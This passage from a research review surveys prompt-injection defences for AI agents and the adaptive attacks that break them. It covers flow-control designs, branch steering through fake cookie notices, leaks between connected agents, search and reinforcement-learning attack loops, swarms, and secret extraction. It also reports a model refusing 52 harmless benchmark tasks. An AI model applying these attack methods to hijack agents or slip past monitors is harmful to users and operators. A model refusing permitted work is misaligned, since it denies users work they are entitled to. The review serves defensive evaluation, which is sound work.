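Costa and colleagues prove that labels and policies can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that a series of steps by the agent never copies a secret into public view. Formally, let g be the combined effect of those steps, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy holds if g(d₁) and g(d₂) also differ only in their secrets.

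The secrets may still affect which steps the agent takes. If an assistant emails the bank only when its owner's balance is low, anyone who sees the email can infer that the balance is low. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every public action after the agent has read a secret. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic and does not cover leaks through clues such as timing.

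CaMeL has no comparable proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out two gaps in its tracking. First, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. For example, if a program changes a public variable only when a secret balance is below some amount, an unchanged variable shows that the balance is at least that amount. CaMeL tightens the variable's label only if the program makes the change, so the unchanged variable still counts as public. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Each refusal can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it. Since the attacker doesn't write the program, they could probably exploit either gap only if the program happened to contain the right pattern.

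Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language with a stronger guarantee. They proved that in every program written in it, data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't affect the probability of anything the observer does see, apart from whether the program finishes. The theorem also shows that untrusted data can't affect trusted results unless the program explicitly marks that data as trusted. They checked the proof in Lean and verified the same software that calls the language model. The guarantee still depends on people labelling the sources correctly and putting checks in the tools that can do damage.

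These theorems are about where data can go under a written policy. They don't guarantee that the policy forbids everything harmful or that a summary is true.

### Attacks that obey the policy

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone as a message. One of the emails can contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The assistant then sends the empty summary to the right person and breaks no rule. A stricter policy could require the contents of the message to be trusted too, but it would block every summary of a stranger's email.

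False payment details can do more damage. When Garby and colleagues ran an agent written in their language on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent's program had marked the file as trusted. If it couldn't do that, the attack would fail, but the agent couldn't pay real bills either. The DeepMind team encountered the same case with CaMeL and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

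A plan can also be too permissive. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs of CaMeL without policies, Garby and colleagues found that the privileged model had written a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore make the agent use any of its tools without departing from the plan.

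### What the guarantees cost

These defences lower benign utility on AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES, with its policies on, to a plain agent using the same model. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tools among several cooperating agents and ran each agent under CaMeL, but without policies.

| Defence and tasks | Model | Completed without the defence | Completed with it |
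|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, office tasks | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES, travel | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES, banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES, workplace messaging | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL without policies, all tasks | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL without policies, all tasks | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL without policies, tasks not refused | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% |

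The last row covers only 45 tasks, because Claude Fable 5 refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. The agent completed less work with FIDES, but FIDES stopped every attack that broke its policies, while 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent.

Better models write better plans, so agents that plan in advance now fail fewer tasks than they did. Policies cause further failures, because they forbid some tasks however good the plan is. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as without them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo test in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks.

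The policies may add little security on a test like this. *SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans first, where planning alone stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. Adding flow checks stopped the remaining 4 but lowered the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a step that a legitimate plan would never contain. Policies matter in the other 47, and an attacker who studied the system would concentrate on those.

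An agent cannot plan some jobs until it has read untrusted data. It can plan how to "summarise my mail" in advance, for example, but how it should "deal with my mail" depends on what the messages contain. Costa and colleagues counted such jobs as 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but more than 40% of its banking and messaging tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), Hempel, Loose and colleagues found that agents using fixed-plan defences completed almost no open-ended work.

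KAIROS runs the agent in a virtual machine and intercepts every file change and network request. It can hold back a doubtful change while the agent carries on, and judge it later by its consequences. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than with no defence. KAIROS guarantees that nothing leaves the machine without a decision, but the decision can be wrong, because a language model judges the doubtful cases and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. When the system refused every doubtful case instead, attacks succeeded about as often as with the model, and the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks.

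*APPA* (2026) tries to recover when a policy blocks a flow, instead of abandoning the task. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results come from tests other than AgentDojo, so they do not show that it would beat CaMeL or FIDES on that benchmark.

Long jobs are especially hard because labels only get stricter as work goes on. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on jobs of up to 20 tool calls, without running any language model. Once an agent had seen something sensitive, all its later calls counted as sensitive too. Letting agents communicate directly instead of through a coordinator helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but no arrangement stopped the labels from spreading. Somebody eventually has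 to decide that a piece of data is safe to release, and a flow-tracking proof doesn't help with that decision.

### Browsers and whole computers

A tool that sends email does one known thing, but a click may close a window or delete an account. An agent that operates a computer also needs the screen's contents to choose where to click, and CaMeL withholds those from its privileged model.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes instructions in advance for every situation it can foresee. A quarantined model then describes the screen, and a check on that description selects which branch of the plan to follow. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected agent kept 57% of the unprotected agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task,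 and 28% when it had one. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because FIDES sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. Plans for using the web usually include a step for dealing with cookie notices. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can mislead the quarantined model, and the agent then clicks on it and arrives at the attacker's website without taking any action outside the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having other models check the result, but each defence failed to stop some versions of the attack.

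One advantage of web pages is that their code can carry labels. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) use such labels in *SPIDES*, a system for browser agents. The operators of trusted sites mark which parts of a page come from other people and who may read each part. The agent initially sees neither the untrusted nor the confidential parts, and the user must approve any action that would break the policy.

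In their test, Zverev and colleagues let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded with any of five models, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks. More than half of the attacks succeeded with each model when the defence was instead based on the browser's usual separation between websites.

This protection depends on both users and site operators. Users had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task, and the test assumed a user who never approves a bad one. Willison worries that people who constantly see such requests will start approving everything. Site operators also have to label their pages correctly, because a site that marks a stranger's review as its own text gives that review the site's authority.

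### In which senses these defences are universal

A correctly built design of this kind is a close to universal defence against attacks that require the system to break a policy, for the same reason that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. It doesn't protect against a false bill or a fake cookie notice, where the attacker gets what they want from an action the policy allows.

The security is also close to universal across models. SPIDES would have stopped the same attacks with any model, because the attacker already controlled the model's output. But the amount of work completed varies a great deal with the model, as the figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 show.

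These defences are furthest from universal in the range of uses they cover. Someone has to write and maintain policies for each system's tools, and tasks that depend on untrusted text either fail or need the user's approval.

Changes to the system can weaken the guarantee, but new attack wording does not. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Instructions hidden in the database then made the messaging agent send job applicants' details to an outside address.

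Under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents individually protected by CaMeL provably loses control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data. The proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with individually protected agents and 0.0% with the remedy. The small gap between the last two figures understates the problem, because the tests used AgentDojo's standard attacks, which had not been adapted to exploit the flaw. A company could therefore lose its guarantee by connecting two agents that are each secure on their own.

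### Why they do little against jailbreaks

CaMeL, FIDES and SPIDES all trust the user's request, but in a jailbreak that request is the attack. If a user asks for a convincing fraud letter, the model can write it from the request and its training, without using tools, third-party text or confidential data. The letter's labels therefore give the system no reason to block it, even though the text itself is harmful. Hempel and colleagues explicitly leave harm from an agent's reply outside the scope of KAIROS.

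Good design does help when a misbehaving user wants the system to take an action. Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds only through code that looks up the order and caps the amount. A customer who persuades the model to exceed the cap still won't receive the larger refund. Hempel and colleagues note that their monitor can cover such users too, if someone other than the user writes the policy.

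That kind of code can check only the wording of a fraud letter, and an honest letter from a bank may use almost the same words. So the developer has to rely on training the model to refuse and on detectors that judge what a text means.

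## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Researchers who defended image classifiers had this trouble years before most people had used a language model. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) broke all ten of the methods it tested for detecting such images. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven of them depended on disrupting the gradient, the calculation that tells an attacker which way to change each pixel. The images that fooled the classifier still existed, and the researchers developed other ways to find them. The problem is easy to state, because the attacker may change each pixel by a small fixed amount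 and wins if the label is wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it nevertheless remains largely unsolved. The paper argues that language models are even harder to defend, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, an attacker can write anything at all, and testers often ask another language model whether an attack succeeded, although the attack may fool that model too.

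### Twelve defences and one method of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve well-known defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

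In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to improve the next proposals. Software can run this loop in several ways. One version uses gradients to choose which words to swap, but the researchers tried it on only one defence because gradients are unreliable when the input is text. In another, a language model with no safety training writes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, with five tries per session. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to write more of whatever scored well. A third version uses search and leaves the attacking model unchanged. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on some of them, and has another model score the results from 1 to 10. It can query the target up to 800 times per case.

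The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents in AgentDojo and could watch what each agent did in response.

The table gives results for the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. The last column gives benign utility on the whole of AgentDojo.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
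|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so its results there reveal nothing about the defences.

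### Why each kind of defence failed

Some defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the model had already been trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the static attack.

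Both defences are designed for hostile text that distracts the model from the user's task. But an attacker can present the forbidden action as a step the task requires, so reminding the model of the task does nothing to discourage it. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to block jailbreaks, also failed. The reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

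Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ, another model trained to resist prompt injection, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Most of the successful reinforcement-learning attacks imitated instructions from the system's developer. The models had learned to resist a fixed collection of attacks that did not include the new ones. With image classifiers, adversarial training produced real robustness only when it generated new attacks throughout training, and only against the type of attack it generated.

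Detectors fail for a different reason. Many successful injections read like routine office procedure, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Protect AI and PIGuard already blocked so much that the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks. The attacker's search also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might lack. This may partly explain why PIGuard did so much worse here than in *AutoDojo*, where the attacker had no such score.

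The remaining defences rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Data Sentinel tests each input by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input. If the model fails to repeat the key, the input has presumably hijacked it. The reinforcement-learning attacker found inputs that passed this test but redefined the real task, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a text judged whether it was spam instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they must have come from something it read. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design, because some injections happened to work only alongside the real request. When the attacker knew the design and could write text that made the agent behave differently in the two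 runs, the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

These defences all try to detect something that earlier attacks had in common, such as suspicious wording or a conflict with the user's task. An attacker can often drop that feature and still make the agent take the same action, so none of these defences is universal across attacks.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues tested human participants and the search attack on the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. They conclude that testers cannot yet rely on automated attacks alone.

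The comparison favours the people because it compares one run of the search with a group of up to 500. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Several runs of the search would probably have done better than one, since its results varied a lot between runs.

MELON looks much stronger when success is counted per attempt. In its challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and 0.4% succeeded with the defence, but at least one attacker still succeeded.

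### How far these results extend

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much effort an attack took, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They don't consider a defence secure if a day's computation on a cluster of processors can break it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defences added little work. Successful searches took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, the highest of the seven. GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the attack's success rate on it from 75% to about 50%. The researchers believe a larger budget would overcome this resistance too, but they didn't test that.

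The percentages also can't be used to rank the twelve defences. The researchers mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat that defence. A 98% success rate at getting harmful answers and a 96% success rate at hijacking an agent, for example, measure different things.

The biggest omission is CaMeL and similar designs, which the researchers left out because an agent that commits to its plan before reading any hostile text would resist the attack in most of the chosen cases, whatever the text contained. The result therefore applies to defences that need a model to recognise or resist an attack, and it gives no reason to doubt the guarantees of designs that don't.

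Other experiments have also broken defences by adapting the attacks, though the damage varies. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences and reported success rates above 50% against every one. One of the agents ran on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and ordinary attacks succeeded against it only 9% of the time when it had no defence. Adapted attacks therefore did far better against the defended agent than ordinary attacks did against the undefended one. A detector that had flagged 61% of the original attacks flagged at most 10% of the adapted ones. Attacks optimised against one defence usually worked best against that defence, so testing a product with attacks that broke a different one may make it look stronger than it is.

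But the attackers in that study had full access to two small models and to the defences, and they never faced several defences at once. Gradient attacks like theirs have since done less well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that gradient attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while attacks found by a language model succeeded 45.2% of the time. The language-model search succeeded only about 5% of the time on GPT-5, and attacks developed on the small models did not transfer to it.

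*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tested Qwen3-4B, comparing the strongest static attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several published defences. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptation clearly matters in all these studies, but one should not expect a rise from near zero to above 90% for every combination of attacker, model and defence.

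### Checking the output for a known secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of defence withstood a very persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's instructions and had a second language model try to extract them in rounds of ten attempts. The attacking model had more than 40 strategies and learned from the chatbot's replies. The attacker is the user, so these attacks are jailbreaks, although the paper calls them prompt injections.

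The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret it revealed and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. Most of the defences looked good at first and then failed suddenly:

| Defence | Round in which a reply first scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
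| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |

After 25 rounds, the last of these defences had leaked nothing worse than a fragment of the instructions, so a tester who stopped there would probably have approved the defence.

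The exception was a check in ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether the check ran alone or with the other defences.

A secret that the developer knows in advance is unusually easy to detect. The program only has to compare each reply with three exact strings. It doesn't need to understand the reply or work out how the attacker got the model to write it. Nobody could compile a similar list of every convincing fraud letter, so success at this task is little evidence that filters will work when they have to judge what a text means.

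Even the figure of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The test counted a leak only if a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of at least seven words from the instructions appeared literally in the reply. The filter looked for much the same things, so the test could hardly have found a leak that the filter missed. Rando and colleagues warn against defences that share a criterion with the judge in this way. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply that encoded the secret or spelled it out letter by letter would have passed both the filter and the test, and their scores don't measure how often that happened. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is safer because a model cannot reveal a password it never received.

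The researchers also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but layers that had each failed separately protected the secrets for 500 rounds when used together. In that test, which kept every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. One secret alone would have scored 0.30, so none came out in literal form. The researchers work for a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product, so the broader claims warrant some caution.

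### What attackers learn from failed attempts

An attacker who makes many attempts might succeed through luck alone, without learning from earlier ones. To test for this, *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) compared two attackers with the same limit of 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the one without that information never succeeded.

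Their main experiment had 945 contests in 21 simulated jobs, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to customers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates had reached 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising. An earlier version, which Jain and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reported rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 attempts.

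The defending model started afresh on each attempt, as it would if the attacker kept opening new conversations. In a separate test, letting the defender remember earlier attempts cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. An operator who can link attempts to one person therefore has an advantage that a model judging each message alone lacks.

Results differed widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. In one job, a coding assistant had another user's password among its materials. When Claude was the attacker, the defending model gave up the protected information in 38 of 60 contests if it was Claude and in 12 if it was Gemini. In another job, the model had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker could invent an official-sounding endorsement. Gemini fell for this in 47 of 60 contests and Claude in none.

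A defence can be just as uneven across jobs. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to distrust later additions that contradicted the main material. The attacker's successes across six jobs fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. They fell from 13 to 0 on the research paper job but stayed at 18 on the password job, where the attack didn't depend on contradicting anything. Someone who tested only the research paper job might have thought the added paragraph solved the problem.

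These simulations had no real tools, and the success rates depend on what counts as a leak. If protected information that a model quotes while refusing also counts, the number of successful attacks in the main experiment rises from 108 to 152.

### Adaptive attacks on defences outside the model

Developers have mostly tested systems such as CaMeL and FIDES with static attacks, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) complain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The proofs behind some of these designs don't cover parts of the system where a language model still makes decisions.

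Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. Narisetty and colleagues tried to persuade that model to permit the attacker's action. Over three runs on part of AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack succeeded against Progent only 2.6% of the time.

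It's hard to know how much of this result is due to Progent. The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the disguise meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to act. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers tried only one form of adapted attack. They didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, the obvious next step for an attacker who knew the rules. Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers build security tools on the same principle, though they say their result is preliminary.

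### Defences that make attacks more expensive

By mid-2025, static prompt injections had stopped working on the leading models, and attacks from a large public contest now rarely succeed against the newest ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The swarm had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 simulated tasks. An attempt succeeded only if it made the target call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details.

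When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking swarm, Gemini 3.6 Flash and three recent open-weight models each resisted on only 1% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted on 10%. Gemini 4 Argon itself withstood the first 150 attempts on 87% of tasks and all 320 on 66%. Argon is far harder to attack than its predecessors, but the swarm still succeeded on about a third of the tasks within 320 attempts.

How hard a model is to attack also depends on the attacker. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Argon resisted on every task for 150 attempts. A developer who had only those models for testing would have recorded a perfect score, and a better attacker would have lowered it to 87% with no change to the defence. Attackers also do better with experience. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's swarm on 35% of tasks when the swarm started each task with no record of earlier successes, but on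 only 5% when the swarm could save strategies that had worked and reuse them on later tasks.

These tests may exaggerate the danger. The unrelated actions were mostly harmless, and a model might refuse one it recognised as harmful. The researchers also switched off the detectors and other defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a swarm running on a weaker model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 attempts per case. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model.

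Needing hundreds of attempts is a serious obstacle if the attacker has to make them all against the victim, because the inbox's owner or the company running the assistant may notice a stream of strange emails. But an attacker can often open an account with the same assistant, practise on their own inbox, and send the victim only what worked. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful series of attempts, 67.2% of the replays succeeded against the same model, compared with 11.8% against the other two models.

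## Experiments on whether defences carry over to new attacks, models and tasks

Training a model or a detector on a successful attack fixes one weakness, but it is a general defence only if it also stops attacks that were not in the training data. Nasr and colleagues beat models trained on fixed collections of attacks, which leaves open whether a better collection would have helped.

### A larger collection of attacks did not make a safer agent

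*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first compared two automated red-teaming tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 cases from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated shopping, software and household jobs in the same format as AgentDojo's. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. PISmith also produced more successful attacks to train on, 7,132 compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282.

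The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks in 40 AgentDojo cases. One attack was static, and the other two made up to about 250 attempts per case to find something that worked. The strongest of the three succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's, although one would expect PISmith's collection to produce the more robust agent.

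There were only 40 cases, so the difference is 19 cases against 11. The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the agent imitates recordings of correct behaviour instead of learning by trial and error. PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but the differences outside the first setup were only one or two cases. This is decent evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that it hurts.

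He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept reusing a few attack strategies. A strategy is the underlying way an attack works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, and it can be worded in thousands of ways. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, it can keep earning rewards by applying it to other tasks. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers noticed that the tool met this measure of variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. An agent that trains on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist one strategy but remain vulnerable to the rest.

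### How PIPETTE looks for new strategies

PIPETTE's attacking model earns an extra reward for a successful attack that uses an unfamiliar strategy. People can sort attacks into strategies by hand, but not thousands of them during a training run, so PIPETTE does it with software:

1. A small language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
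2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic strategies that can approximately reproduce every description, using only a few strategies for each. These form the dictionary.
4. When a new attack succeeds, another language model rates how fully the closest strategies in the dictionary explain it, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

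If that rating is E, the extra reward is 1 − E for a successful attack and zero for a failed one. An attack that is only a rewording has an E near 1 and gets almost no extra reward, while a successful attack with an E of 0.25 gets 0.75. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacking model can't gain by going back to them.

To check whether the other tools had stopped finding new strategies, He and colleagues also built dictionaries from those tools' attacks and measured how well each dictionary explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These scores depend on a language model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human judgement.

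The table shows how many of the 40 cases the strongest unfamiliar attack won after training on each tool's collection.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

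These results overstate how well imitation protects agents. On Llama, it cut benign utility from 40% to between 15% and 30%, and an agent that gets less done is probably harder to hijack.

PIPETTE's collection was best in all four setups, but it was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because PISmith's collection was two-thirds larger than RL-Hammer's and brought no clear benefit, while PIPETTE's was only 16% larger than PISmith's and did much better. But the tools also sampled their attacks differently, and He and colleagues do not claim that variety explains the whole difference. A cleaner test would be to train on collections of equal size that differ only in the number of strategies.

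He and colleagues cite two earlier studies of jailbreaks that also favour variety over quantity. The comparison between tools covers only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also applied the full PIPETTE method to models with 20 and 27 billion parameters, but didn't train those models on the other tools' attacks, so the results don't show whether variety caused the improvement. Larger models probably also learn more from a new strategy than from another rewording, but this experiment doesn't test that.

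### Training the agent to finish the job

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Before acting, the agent has to check whether the material it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It earns the main reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

That reward doesn't identify which part of the agent's output was at fault. PIPETTE therefore calculates how probable each token would have been if someone had pointed out the injection and told the agent to ignore it, and if they had told the agent to obey it instead. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second serves as a further reward, which is positive when the token is more probable under the instruction to ignore the attack and negative when it is less probable.

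The checks and the token-level reward improved usefulness more than security. On Qwen3-4B, training on PIPETTE's attacks with the main reward alone cut one static attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, but also lowered benign utility from 61.9% to 59.8%. With both additions, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time and benign utility rose to 65.0%.

The complete PIPETTE method, trained only on AgentDyn, did well on two other benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, it cut the average success rate of five static attacks from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 47.3% to 2.2% on gpt-oss-20b. The two search attacks had success rates between 0% and 10% on the three models tested. PIPETTE reduced the stronger search attack's success rate from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% on gpt-oss-20b. Benign utility stayed within about a percentage point of the original on both models.

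AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share many tools and some similar attacker goals, so the change of benchmark was smaller than it sounds. The attackers were also weak. Nasr and colleagues used the stronger search to beat Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving the attacks. Here a model with 4 billion parameters wrote them, and the search succeeded in only 12.5% of cases against a smaller version of Meta SecAlign. It succeeded in 2.5% against PIPETTE, so PIPETTE's training does seem better. But the attacker had no instructions about how PIPETTE works, and a figure of 0–10% against such an attacker is weak evidence of how PIPETTE would do against a strong one.

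### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Developers often test a detector on examples held back at random from the collection used to train it, which can overstate how well it handles new attacks. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector scored 100% on this kind of test, but 75.5% when the researchers kept three types of attack out of its training. In the random test, 70.1% of the held-back examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example.

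Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a larger version of this test on 18 public datasets, which contain about 105,000 attacks and harmless texts. The detector was a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then tested the classifier on each dataset in turn after training it on all the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, was 0.996 in the usual kind of test and 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

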